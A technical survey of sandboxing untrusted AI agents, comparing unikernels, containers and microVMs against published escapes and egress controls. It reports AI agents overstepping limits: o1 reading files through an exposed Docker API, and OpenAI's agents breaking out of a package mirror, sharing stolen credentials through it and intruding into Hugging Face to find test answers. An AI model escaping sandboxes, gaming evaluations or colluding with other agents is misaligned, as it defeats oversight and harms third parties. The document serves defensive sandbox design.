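*Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization* (Wollman and Hastings, 2026) adds a limited form of ASLR to OSv, which still had none by default, with 93 lines of code. The patch randomizes where the application and its stacks begin, but not where its libraries load. Wollman and Hastings report little effect on performance. The patched version booted 3 to 5% more slowly in two of their three comparisons and 13% faster in the third, so any slowdown is probably small, but the measurements are too noisy to estimate it precisely. The result makes it hard to justify leaving ASLR out for speed.

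Unikraft's 2026 release can refresh its random number generator at regular intervals or on request, which could help with guests restored from the same snapshot. The builder has to turn on the regular refresh and supply a hardware source of randomness.

These protections matter most when an attacker has to exploit a bug in a fixed program, such as a document converter that reads hostile files. They matter less when the agent's own code is the threat, because that code is already running and the lack of a shell does little to stop it. It then matters more whether the code can take over the guest kernel. Native application code starts with the kernel's privileges in Unikraft and OSv, but in Nanos it normally has to exploit a kernel bug first. For the host's security, a builder should treat a unikernel that doesn't separate the application from the kernel like a Linux guest whose root user can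 load modules.

### What the vendor's line counts leave out

In its article on microVMs, Unikraft estimates that a virtual machine's security depends on about 250,000 lines of code, compared with 40 million for a container. It calls the figures rough, but more importantly, they count different things.

The virtual machine figure covers only KVM. It leaves out the rest of the host kernel and the VMM, both of which *Unikernels as Processes* (2018) includes in the typical unikernel design. The container figure covers the whole Linux source tree, including drivers and code for processor types that no single machine uses.

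The two totals would be similar if they were counted the same way. The virtual machine's advantage is that the agent's code can reach little of the host kernel, which neither figure measures. The estimate is also not a reason to prefer a unikernel, since it would be the same for a full Ubuntu guest.

A unikernel can reduce the host's attack surface if it runs on a simpler VMM. Michaels and Dileo mention ukvm, a VMM designed to give certain unikernels fewer ways to reach the hypervisor. The builder would have to compare ukvm with Firecracker, which has already removed most devices.

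### Hyperlight with Nanvix, and LiteBox

Two Microsoft projects aim for more compatibility than a bare single-purpose guest while keeping the interface to the host narrow.

Hyperlight is a library for running untrusted functions in very small virtual machines. Heise online's *Hyperlight meets WebAssembly* reports that Microsoft introduced it in November 2024 and later handed it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. Microsoft's *Hyperlight* (2025) gives an execution time of 0.9 milliseconds. A plain Hyperlight guest has no system calls, so ordinary Linux software won't run in it. The guest can only call functions that the developer explicitly exposes through the host program.

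In January 2026, Microsoft described combining Hyperlight with Nanvix, a microkernel from its research division. Nanvix offers more than 150 Unix-style system calls and supports Python, JavaScript, Rust and C programs. As a microkernel, it keeps only essential services in ring 0 and leaves the rest to ordinary guest programs or the host. Each service that reaches the host adds to the host's attack surface, so a builder should find out which ones do.

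The combination of Hyperlight and Nanvix isn't ready for a production host. *hyperlight-nanvix* describes the project as a prototype with no guarantee that it works, and Ecosyste.ms' *Nanvix* lists the microkernel as a research operating system.

LiteBox is a library operating system, which supplies operating system functions as a library that runs with the application. OSnews' *Microsoft Research releases LiteBox, a new library operating system* quotes the project's description of its two interfaces, a "North" side that serves programs and a "South" side that connects to the underlying platform. Possible uses include running unmodified Linux programs on Windows and sandboxing them on Linux. Help Net Security's *Microsoft launches LiteBox, a security-focused open-source library OS* also describes using it as a separate secure kernel that protects an ordinary guest kernel.

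Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Unveils LiteBox, a Rust-Based Approach to Secure Sandboxing* (2026) contrasts LiteBox with containers, which share the host's kernel. That contrast is too strong when LiteBox runs as an ordinary Linux process, because the host kernel still handles any requests LiteBox passes on. LiteBox then resembles gVisor more than a microVM.

ADMIN Magazine's *Microsoft Announces Open Source Litebox OS* (2026) reports that LiteBox's developers were still working towards a stable release in February 2026. Microsoft advised users to wait for that release or plan for changes, according to heise online's *Microsoft Releases LiteBox*. LiteBox is worth trying in experiments, but gVisor, which has years of production use, is the better choice for a host that needs a userspace kernel now.

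### Which agents a unikernel can serve

**A Python calculator** is a good fit. It runs one short-lived process and needs few operating system features, and *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* (2024) describes this kind of work as ideal for unikernels. The operator can start a new guest for each request and discard it afterwards. Nanos is the most natural candidate of the three because it keeps the kernel separate from the application. The builder can leave out the network card, but should test the exact interpreter and libraries, including NumPy if the tool uses it.

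A coding agent that installs packages and runs tests needs a Linux guest because it has to start programs that nobody chose in advance and run several at once. Supporting one more system call in a unikernel wouldn't make that possible. A small Linux kernel is somewhat slower than a unikernel, but the shell, package manager and test runner still work on it.

These unikernels are an even worse fit for an agent that needs tools such as container daemons, debuggers and browsers. Those tools all depend on multiple processes, and most also need Linux features that these unikernels don't provide.

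A coding agent can still use a unikernel for one fixed job, such as converting untrusted documents to plain text. The agent's Linux microVM could send the documents over the network to a converter running as a unikernel, which would return the text. A bug in the converter would expose only that small guest at first, as long as the guest holds no credentials and can't initiate connections.

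## What published escapes show about containers and virtual machines

The designs described so far differ mainly in how much host code a hostile agent can reach. Published escapes are a partial check on whether that difference matters in practice. Container escapes have exploited bugs in the runtime that launches containers, the kernel they share and the tools that give them access to GPUs, and sometimes misconfiguration. Virtual machine escapes have exploited bugs in the VMM and in the host kernel code that serves every guest.

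The table lists the main cases. A CVE number identifies a vulnerability in a public catalogue. The last column names a control that would have helped before a fix existed.

| Case | What failed | What the attacker needed | Boundary crossed | Fix | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-5736 | runc | Root in a container that somebody starts or enters | Container to host root | runc releases after 1.0-rc6 | A user namespace without the host's root |
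| CVE-2024-21626 | runc | A malicious image or start-up setting | Container to host files | runc 1.1.12 | Trusted images and settings only |
| Three runc bugs, 2025 | runc | Control of the container's mounts | Container to host root | runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 | Rootless containers, in most cases |
| CVE-2022-0185 | Shared kernel | `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, or permission to create a user namespace | Container to host kernel | Linux 5.16.2 | Withholding both |
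| Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847) | Shared kernel | Read access to a file | Container to files cached by the host | Linux 5.16.11 and updates to older series | A separate guest kernel |
| Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) | Shared kernel | Permission to create an AF_ALG socket | Container to files cached by the host | Kernel update | Blocking AF_ALG |
| ZDI-CAN-33367, 2026 | Shared kernel | Read access to a file | Ordinary user to root's files | Kernel update | A separate guest kernel |
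| CVE-2026-98276 | Shared kernel | Permission to run code | Ordinary program to kernel memory | Kernel update | A separate guest kernel |
| CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2025-23266 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | A malicious image on a GPU host | Container to host | Toolkit 1.16.2 and 1.17.8 | Running the toolkit inside a virtual machine |
| Exposed Docker API, 2024 | Configuration | Network access to the API | Container to host files | Closing the API | A firewall between sandbox and host |
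| CVE-2026-5747 | Firecracker | Root in the guest, with PCI on | Guest to VMM | Firecracker 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 | Keeping the default MMIO |
| CVE-2026-9539 | libslirp, a networking library that QEMU can use | A guest whose network runs through it | Guest to VMM | A later libslirp | A VMM without libslirp |
| PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) | Host networking code | Control of a guest with a virtual network card | Guest to host kernel | Kernel update | Leaving out the network card |

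A microVM around the container would have helped in nearly every container case, because the attacker would have gained control of a guest instead of the host.

### Bugs in the container runtime

A runtime such as runc starts with the host's privileges. It prepares the container's files and mounts, applies the restrictions and then starts the container's program. During preparation, it handles files from an image that an attacker may have written, so a mistake in runc can let the attacker use its privileges against the host. The container's seccomp filter does little to prevent this because it restricts the agent's process, not runc.

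The 2019 bug let root in a container replace the runc program on the host, but only when somebody started or entered the container. Administrators do this occasionally, but an agent's harness may enter the container for every command, so an agent would have met this condition almost continuously. In the 2024 bug, runc left a host directory open to a new container.

runc's developers fixed three more bugs in November 2025. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, explains that all three let an attacker get around runc's limits on writing to `/proc`, where some files control the host's kernel. The attacker has to choose the container's mounts, through an untrusted image or a Dockerfile (the instructions from which Docker builds an image).

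An agent meets that condition when it builds a project's Dockerfile with the host's Docker, which is an ordinary coding task, but not when it only runs commands in an image its operator built. Docker's design for agents avoids the problem by putting a complete Docker Engine inside each microVM.

Sarai also lists which existing controls help:

| Control | CVE-2025-31133 | CVE-2025-52565 | CVE-2025-52881 |
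|---|---|---|---|
| User namespace without the host's root | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks most of it, if runc also runs without root |
| Ordinary user inside the container, unable to become root | Blocks it | Blocks it | Not listed |
| Default AppArmor profile | Blocks it | Doesn't help | Doesn't stop the full attack |
| Default SELinux policy | Doesn't help | Should block it | Doesn't stop the full attack |

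An attacker can use CVE-2025-52881 to bypass AppArmor and SELinux, so neither reliably protects against an attacker who combines the bugs. User namespaces are the most useful control in the table because they don't depend on runc applying a security module's label correctly.

Each bug scored 7.3 out of 10 for severity. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025) repeats this score for CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881. The score covers only runc, and Sarai expects a much higher one for Docker or Kubernetes as a whole.

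Switching from runc to another runtime would not have reliably avoided these bugs. Sarai reports that two alternatives, crun and youki, appeared to have similar flaws, and calls the bugs "very easy-to-make logic flaws". Memory safety didn't prevent them in runc, which is written mostly in Go. LXC appeared to have similar bugs too, but its developers consider any container without a user namespace fundamentally insecure and don't treat such escapes as security issues.

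Fixes can also be incomplete. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) traces CVE-2025-52881 to an incomplete fix for a 2019 flaw. Sarai acknowledges that runc's developers knew such an attack was possible and had discussed it publicly. They were still working on a more thorough fix when other researchers reported the bug.

### Bugs in the shared kernel

CVE-2022-0185 was a memory bug in the kernel's code for setting up filesystems. Reaching it required `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, which an unprivileged program could get by creating a user namespace. Docker's default seccomp profile blocked this route, but Kubernetes applied no profile by default.

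Edera's *Minimal Is No Longer Enough* treats this bug and CVE-2024-1086, a packet-filtering flaw, as symptoms of a system call boundary that is too broad. Edera sells a stronger form of isolation, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The diagnosis is fair, but blocking the creation of new user namespaces would also have stopped the usual exploits of both bugs.

iximiuz Labs argues that relying on user namespaces to contain kernel vulnerabilities may make matters worse, while Sarai recommends them as a defense against the runc bugs. The two positions are compatible if the launcher creates one user namespace and stops the agent from creating others.

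Dirty Pipe, Copy Fail and ZDI-CAN-33367 exploited a different shared resource, the page cache, where the kernel keeps in-memory copies of files that programs have read, to make later reads faster. All three bugs let a program change the cached contents of a file that it had permission only to read. Containers started from the same image often share these cached copies, and host programs may use them too. Namespaces give each container its own view of the directory tree but not its own page cache.

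Docker could block Copy Fail with a seccomp filter because the exploit needed a rarely used socket type. Dirty Pipe needed only system calls that ordinary programs use all the time, so a filter strict enough to stop it would also have stopped a coding agent from working.

The Linux kernel bug ZDI-CAN-33367 became public on October 21, 2026, when someone reported it to the kernel's security team and its public mailing lists. According to AlmaLinux's *ZDI-CAN-33367* (2026), the bug affected versions 8, 9 and 10 of AlmaLinux, a Linux distribution for servers, and corrected kernels were available for testing two days after the report.

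A microVM's guest kernel keeps its own page cache, so changing that cache doesn't normally affect the host or another tenant. E2B said in its *Insights* on April 30, 2026 that Copy Fail did not affect its Firecracker sandboxes. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it is consistent with this design.

Removing unusual kernel features doesn't protect against flaws in the features agents need. AlmaLinux's *CVE-2026-98276* (2026) describes a timing error in the kernel's socket code that can make the kernel use a UDP socket's memory after releasing it. An attacker needs a local account that can run code, but no special privileges. Most agents need UDP to look up server names, so a builder can't simply block it as Docker blocked AF_ALG. The TCP flaw that The Hacker News reported in October 2026 was the same type of memory error.

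A local kernel bug may let an attacker gain root without letting them leave the container's namespaces. But those namespaces exist only as data in the kernel's memory, so a bug that gives an attacker reliable control of that memory usually lets them escape the container. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore advises using a hypervisor at minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges.

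### GPU tools and configuration mistakes

A container needs driver libraries and device files to use an NVIDIA GPU. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit supplies them while the container starts. Like runc, it runs with high privileges on the host and handles files from an image that an attacker may have written.

In September 2024, NVIDIA fixed CVE-2024-0132, a bug in its Container Toolkit that a malicious image could use to access the host's files. The fix was incomplete, and NVIDIA issued another in early 2025 as CVE-2025-23359. In July 2025, it fixed CVE-2025-23266, a different flaw in how the toolkit prepared containers. NVIDIA gave both CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2025-23266 a severity score of 9.0 out of 10.

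None of these flaws was in the GPU driver, so a builder who reviews only the driver's many `ioctl` codes would miss them. A host that never runs GPU workloads can remove the toolkit. If a host needs GPUs, the builder can assign one to a virtual machine and run the toolkit there, so that an attacker who exploits the toolkit is still inside the guest.

Configuration mistakes can expose a host even when all its software is up to date. In an early example from 2024, OpenAI's o1 model was undergoing a security test when it found a Docker API that the operators had left reachable on the evaluation host, and used it to read protected files. Docker worked as designed, since anyone with access to this API can start a container with access to the host's files.

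*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduces SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of 18 container sandboxes with planted weaknesses. In the paper's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped from each sandbox in at least one of five attempts.

To keep a build working, a developer may make a container privileged, mount a host directory that the agent can write to, or give the agent the host's Docker socket. Each of these mistakes can give the agent control of the host without an exploit. A smaller kernel wouldn't help, because the developer granted the access deliberately.

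### Bugs in the VMM

Firecracker's PCI flaw was a bug in device emulation, as was VENOM, an older flaw in QEMU's floppy disk controller that QEMU's developers fixed in 2015. An attacker could reach VENOM's faulty code even if the guest had no virtual floppy drive. Turning a device off in the configuration may thus leave some of its code reachable, so compiling the VMM without that code is safer.

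VMM bugs usually require more access to exploit than shared-kernel bugs. The PCI flaw, for example, required root in the guest, while Dirty Pipe required only an ordinary process.

### An AI agent against an ordinary virtual machine

In August 2026, Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits tested whether an AI agent could break out of a normal virtual machine. The agent used GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work that Trail of Bits had received for evaluation. The target was a QEMU/KVM guest on a Linux development machine with an AMD processor, and the agent had to break out of it to read a particular file on the host (Dinaburg, 2026, *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*).

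Dinaburg updated the host after each success:

| State of the host | Flaws the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 12 with an outdated kernel | A host kernel bug called Januscape, disclosed a few weeks earlier | The attempt froze the host after about an hour |
| Debian 12's latest kernel | Two libslirp bugs, both already fixed by its developers but not in Debian 12 | Escape |
| The same, with the newest QEMU and libslirp and fewer QEMU features | Three previously unknown bugs and one that the kernel's developers had already fixed | Escape |

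Dinaburg counts all three as escapes, but the Januscape attempt crashed the host before the agent could read the file, so it was a serious attack but not a completed escape. The agent built the exploit itself because none was public, and Dinaburg had no doubt that further revision would have made it work.

The last result matters most because updating software would not have removed three of the four bugs. CyberInsider reports that the final chain used one flaw in QEMU, two in KVM and one in libslirp. The agent worked for about 12 hours with little guidance and abandoned several approaches that failed. It also found bugs it didn't need for the escape.

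Several features of the test limit how far the result applies:

- *It involved one developer's machine.* The host ran a distribution that Debian had already replaced with a newer release, and some fixes had never reached it. Even in the final stage, only QEMU and libslirp came from the newest source. The kernel was still Debian's.
- *Dinaburg had turned off the host's protections against processor flaws.* The agent tried to exploit this but found the method too unreliable. The setting therefore doesn't explain the final escape.
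- *The agent started outside the guest and logged in to it.* Dinaburg did this because failed attempts could freeze the guest. It may also have helped the agent learn what software the host ran, which an agent confined to the guest would have had to work out.
- *A person restarted the host after each crash.* On a monitored production server, repeated crashes might have alerted the operator before the agent succeeded.

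The agent found a known flaw in the host's print server, which it could reach over the network, but AppArmor did stop it from completing the attack. Running virtual machines doesn't require a print server, so a dedicated sandbox host could have left it out.

The test shows that a capable agent can find and combine new flaws in a common setup within hours, but it doesn't give a probability that an agent will escape from a typical virtual machine. The warning Schneier published about off-the-shelf virtual machines came from Dinaburg's account of this test. It is well supported for a desktop-style QEMU guest, which many developers would use.

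Dinaburg also tried Firecracker, and tl;dr sec's *VMs won't contain Cyber-capable Agents, AWS AI Security Analyst, Decompilers vs LLMs* reports that it was the only environment the agent failed to escape. But the agent crashed the host, and famesystems (2026) reports that Dinaburg thinks more time might have changed the outcome. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) describes Firecracker as providing "some containment".

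The chain of bugs used to escape QEMU helps explain Firecracker's better result. Firecracker uses neither QEMU's device code nor libslirp, so it would not have had two of the four bugs, though it does use KVM, where the other two were found. Removing part of a chain makes an escape harder, but the remaining bugs are not harmless, and a crash can still stop every tenant's work.

### Vercel's challenge and PwnEscape

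Vercel's public challenge tested a more carefully built target. For two weeks from August 18, 2026, researchers could attack Vercel's Firecracker sandboxes or the firewall around them. The company paid only for attacks they demonstrated on a live sandbox.

On October 3, Vercel's chief executive confirmed that Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai had found a previously unknown flaw, and described it as being in KVM. Early coverage repeated this description. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) repeats a claim that Yibelo received $50,000, the maximum bounty for one report.

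The technical details contradicted that description. AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026) places the flaw in the host kernel's IPv4 networking code. A guest can attach information to a packet so that the host finishes preparing it. The host kernel used this information without checking it properly. The attack didn't require a bug in Firecracker, because the vulnerable code ran after Firecracker had passed the packet to the host kernel.

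The flaw had three possible effects, and the evidence for them differs:

| Effect | Where Yibelo demonstrated it |
|---|---|
| Reading the host kernel's memory | Vercel's production sandboxes |
| Crashing the host and every sandbox on it | Yibelo's own machines |
| Running code as root on the host | Yibelo's own machines |

The Hacker News reports that each packet could return about 32 bytes of host memory, and that a guest could keep sending packets. Vercel said none of the reports it received showed anyone reading a customer's files, secrets or application data. That is reassuring about what happened during the challenge, but less so about what the flaw could expose, because kernel memory can contain fragments of other tenants' network traffic.

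Yibelo set up the other machines to match Vercel's, so those results are relevant to production. But they don't prove that the same attack would have run code on a Vercel server, and Yibelo explicitly made no such claim. By mid-October, nobody had reported the flaw being used in a real attack.

In November 2026, researchers demonstrated a Firecracker breakout based on PwnEscape, according to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*.

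PwnEscape weakens the usual claim that escaping from a well-confined microVM takes two bugs, one in the VMM and another in the host kernel. The flaw was in host kernel code that the guest's packets reached directly. The jailer and seccomp filters restrict the Firecracker process, so they could not stop the attack. pwn.ai considered Vercel's sandbox better hardened than the industry norm and found no mistake in its configuration.

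A Python calculator that needs no network could run without a virtual network card, which would have removed this route of attack. AlmaLinux describes the attacker as someone who controls the guest, so restrictions inside the guest might have added a step to the attack. Neither measure would have protected a host running a coding agent with root and a network connection.

The vulnerable code dated from 2008 and 2010, so it had been in Linux for up to 18 years. The bug's age doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Li and colleagues that commonly used kernel code contains fewer severe bugs, because everyday use would seldom have produced the deliberately inconsistent packets that revealed this one. Yibelo's team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as its main reasoning tool, while people directed the search and checked the results. Similar searches may uncover more old bugs in heavily used code.

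The Linux fix adds a check in five places. Its author calls it "a defence in depth measure", and The Hacker News describes it as deliberately partial. Operators who installed the October update should therefore watch for later changes to the same code.

Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that Vercel Sandbox had a separate weakness in its network filter that could let an agent send data to unapproved destinations.

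### Why counting escapes is misleading

The public record undercounts sandbox failures. An exposed Docker API or an unsafe mount usually gets no CVE number, because the software is working as designed. Providers may fix problems in their own services without disclosing them, and attackers have no reason to report what they find. The public knows how an OpenAI agent reached Hugging Face largely because OpenAI chose to explain it.

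Developers also fix bugs without recognising that they affect security. Two of the bugs in Dinaburg's test, one in libslirp and one in the host kernel, had public fixes that nobody had labelled as security fixes. A CVE count would not have included either bug, but the agent found both by examining the code.

The number of known bugs also depends on how hard people look. SemiAnalysis' *most neoclouds suck at security* studied members of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that gives selected organisations access to AI models for finding vulnerabilities. After the project began, members' reported security fixes rose significantly compared with those of other organisations. Members had better tools for finding bugs, and SemiAnalysis points out that reporting many fixes was also good publicity, so the rise probably doesn't mean that their software had become less safe.

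Differences in search effort also affect comparisons between sandboxes. Vercel offered up to $1 million for attacks on its microVMs and learned of a serious flaw. A provider that has never invited outside testing may have no published escapes, but that doesn't make it safer. Andronchik and Lokhmakov note that two 2026 surveys of AI agent security both lacked detailed measurements of individual sandbox technologies, so there is little other data to correct for these differences.

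A failed attack can also mislead. The agent that attacked Firecracker didn't escape, even though PwnEscape is old enough that it was almost certainly present in Dinaburg's host kernel at the time. A usable path from Firecracker to the host became known within two months.

Dirty Pipe needed one bug and an ordinary process with read access to a file. The last QEMU escape needed four bugs, and PwnEscape needed one bug plus control of a guest. These cases support running hostile code in a microVM instead of a container, because the microVM keeps most shared-kernel bugs out of the agent's reach. They don't establish a fixed number of bugs that an attacker needs to escape a microVM.

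Replacing QEMU with a smaller VMM removes emulated devices and libraries, which would have broken the exploit chain that Dinaburg's agent used. But it leaves all of the host kernel's code in place, including the networking code that contained PwnEscape.

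## Ways out that a kernel boundary does not stop

An agent in a perfectly isolated microVM can still send a customer's source code to a stranger if the host lets it connect to the internet. It can also misuse a password placed in the sandbox, or write a file that a program on the host later runs. None of this requires a bug in KVM, the VMM or either kernel, so shrinking the attack surface doesn't prevent it.

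### Permitted network paths

Most agents need some network access, if only to reach a model or install a package. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Tuttle (2026) points out that code with unrestricted access can upload anything it can read, probe internal services and attack other systems without leaving its microVM. Tuttle writes for Vercel, which sells a sandbox with a firewall, but the point holds for any product, because the host kernel handles a connection carrying stolen data like any other connection.

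In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got a long way through one narrow opening. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents had no direct internet access and could only install packages through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI hosted and that fetched packages from public registries. The later technical report by OpenAI gives the sequence:

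| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in the package service |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to the service |
| July 5–6 | OpenAI takes the service offline, rebuilds it and blocks the flawed functions |
| July 7 | The tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 10–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
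| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown AI agent |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |

After the tests resumed, the repair kept the agents offline for about a day. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that the patched release of Artifactory lists eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI, so blocking the known flaws one by one was unlikely to be enough.

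The agents were looking for answers to their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. They behaved like the overzealous agent that seeks root access to finish its job, but they had an attacker's skills.

At Hugging Face, the agents combined user credentials they found on the public internet with flaws in how the company processed datasets. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production workers, gained root on at least one production machine and copied four private code repositories. They also obtained production credentials and some private data, including a 731 MB benchmark file from a user's account.

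Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and verified that its published packages and container images were clean. It wrote this before it knew who was responsible and while it was still checking whether the intrusion had reached customers' data, so OpenAI's later account is fuller.

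The kernel boundary did not hold throughout the incident. On July 9, two agents separately gained root in the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. OpenAI's network controls still kept one of them off the internet until it exploited the package service, which other agents had already used to get online the day before. On July 19, agents also used a published kernel flaw to take over one of OpenAI's own machines, which played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

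As emergency measures, OpenAI required a microVM for every workload in that research environment, initially blocked all outbound traffic, and removed the package service. Only the last two would have closed the path to Hugging Face. OpenAI has since added independent network controls around each sandbox and around the cluster. It has also barred high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except through a cached service that some workflows need.

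Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules for what its clusters will run. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool flagged the agents' network scanning on June 27, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test.

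OpenAI was not the only developer with such trouble. The Stack mentions sandbox incidents at Anthropic and Meta as well.

### Default-deny egress, enforced on the host

The matching control is to block all outbound traffic except to destinations the task needs. The host has to enforce the rules, because an agent with root in a microVM can change any firewall inside it.

Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* describes one version. The host redirects the guest's TCP connections and name lookups through a firewall. When the guest opens an encrypted connection, the firewall reads the server name sent unencrypted at the start, compares it with the permitted names, and either forwards the connection or drops it. Several settings have surprising effects:

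| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| No policy chosen | The sandbox can reach the whole internet |
| A custom policy that permits nothing | The firewall blocks everything, including name lookups |
| A permitted range of addresses | Rules about server names don't apply within that range |
| Permitted addresses but no permitted names | The guest can look up any name, and the lookups can carry data out |
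| A permitted name on infrastructure shared with other sites | A request may reach one of those other sites |

Cloudflare (2026) offers a similar list for its sandboxes. Setting `allowedHosts` makes the policy deny by default, and an operator can change the rules while the sandbox runs.

The list controls which server a connection reaches first, but not what that server does next. In October 2026, the security startup AIR disclosed a flaw of this kind in Vercel's filter. Smalley reports that an agent could exploit the way servers handle digital certificates to make an approved server contact an unapproved one and pass data along. The sandbox never contacted the attacker's server, so its traffic looked normal. AIR knew of no real attacks but thought the flaw had existed for a long time. It said Vercel needed time to work out a fix.

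An allowlist still stops the simplest and most common kind of data theft, a direct upload to an attacker's server. But a short list of single-purpose servers is safer than a long one, and data the agent doesn't need should stay out of the sandbox.

Tuttle suggests allowing access to the package registry during a trusted setup step and removing that access before generated code runs. This suits a tool with fixed dependencies, but a coding agent often discovers partway through a task that it needs another package, so the operator usually has to keep a registry or an internal mirror reachable. OpenAI had such a mirror. A mirror that hostile agents might use should accept only package download requests and be able to connect only to the registries it copies, so that an agent that takes it over gains little additional access.

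### Credentials inside the sandbox

Any program in a sandbox can usually read a key stored there in a file or environment variable. A malicious install script can copy the key to another machine, where an attacker can use it long after the sandbox is gone.

Even a credential with few permissions can do harm if many sandboxes share it. OpenAI gave its agents one login for downloading packages, and the agents used it, without any exploit, to leave notes for one another in the package service. Over time the notes became a message board where agents shared techniques and stolen credentials, so a discovery in one sandbox helped agents in others. Separate virtual machines don't prevent such cooperation if they can all write to the same service.

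At Hugging Face, the agents used credentials on the compromised workers to go from running code in a single worker to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

A host can avoid putting keys in the sandbox by adding them to requests on the way out. With Vercel's firewall, this takes four steps:

1. The host creates a certificate authority for one sandbox and makes software in the guest accept its certificates.
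2. The agent's program sends an ordinary encrypted request without a key.
3. The firewall decrypts the request, checks its path and method, and adds the key.
4. The firewall opens a new encrypted connection to the real service and forwards the request.

Cloudflare's design also creates a certificate authority for each sandbox and keeps the private key in a separate process outside it.

This policy, in Vercel's format, permits one operation on one service:

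```json
{
  "allow": {
    "api.example.com": [
      {
        "match": {
          "method": ["POST"],
          "path": { "exact": "/v1/messages" }
        },
        "transform": [
          { "headers": { "x-api-key": "KEY_HELD_BY_THE_HOST" } }
        ]
      },
      { "response": { "statusCode": 403 } }
    ]
  }
}
```

The first rule adds the key to matching requests, and the second refuses all others. The `match` block only selects which requests get the key, so without the second rule, all other requests would still reach the service. An attacker could then supply a different key and upload data to their own account. A builder could easily leave out the second rule because the `match` block looks like a restriction.

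Code in the sandbox can still use the permitted operation for as long as the policy allows it, so a hostile agent might run up a large bill or delete records if the key permits it. The key therefore needs narrow permissions and a spending limit. The method also doesn't cover every protocol. Vercel's firewall, for example, can't add credentials to Postgres connections, so an agent that needs a Postgres database should get a temporary account with access to only the tables it works on.

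### Files that a host program later acts on

A developer usually wants to keep the agent's work, so files have to leave the sandbox. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) report seven ways past the sandboxes of four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. All three researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells a product that monitors this kind of activity on developers' machines.

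In most of the seven cases, the agent obeyed its restrictions and wrote a file inside the project directory. A program outside the sandbox, such as a code editor's extension, then ran the file or followed instructions in it. Cohen and colleagues sort the findings into four groups:

| Weakness | What went wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that allow by default | The sandbox left open an operating system feature that nobody had thought to block | Deny by default |
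| Project settings that can run code | A host program acted on settings or tools that the agent had changed | Protect those files, or run the program in the sandbox too |
| Approval by command name | A command that normally only reads could do more with certain options | Check the whole command, including its options |
| A privileged service within reach | The agent could ask a service such as Docker to do what the sandbox forbade | Block access to the service |

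Vendors fixed five of the problems. Google accepted the two in Antigravity as valid but lowered their severity. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* says that Google then "moved on". Google considered the two problems difficult to exploit because an attacker must first get a developer to trust a malicious project or otherwise mislead them. That is a weak defence for a coding agent, because opening unfamiliar projects is part of its normal work.

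These products restrict processes on the developer's machine, but a microVM with a shared project directory would have the same problem, because the agent writes the file in the guest and the editor on the host then reads it. The most thorough remedy is to run the editor's extensions, test runners and other helpers inside the guest, and leave only the display on the host.

Read-only mounts protect files that the agent has no reason to change. In this Docker command, the agent can edit the project but not Git's data or the editor's settings:

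```sh
docker run --rm \
  --mount type=bind,src="$PWD",dst=/work \
  --mount type=bind,src="$PWD/.git",dst=/work/.git,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src="$PWD/.vscode",dst=/work/.vscode,readonly \
  agent-tools
```

Both protected directories must exist before the container starts, or Docker reports an error. The agent can't commit its work, because a commit writes to `.git`, so the developer must commit from outside the container. With a microVM, the host must make the shared directory or disk read-only, because root in the guest can undo a setting made inside the guest.

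A list of protected paths is easy to get wrong. One flaw in Cursor got past a rule that identified Git's files by their location. It is safer to give the agent a copy of the project and take back only a patch, a text file that lists the agent's changes. A small program on the host can then hold back changes to files that run automatically, such as Git hooks, editor tasks, package install scripts and build server instructions.

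The remaining changes are still untrusted code. If the developer runs the test suite on a laptop, the agent's code runs there with the developer's permissions. Tests and builds should therefore run in a sandbox until somebody has reviewed the changes, and the build server shouldn't hold keys for publishing software while it tests them.

### Red Hat's comparison

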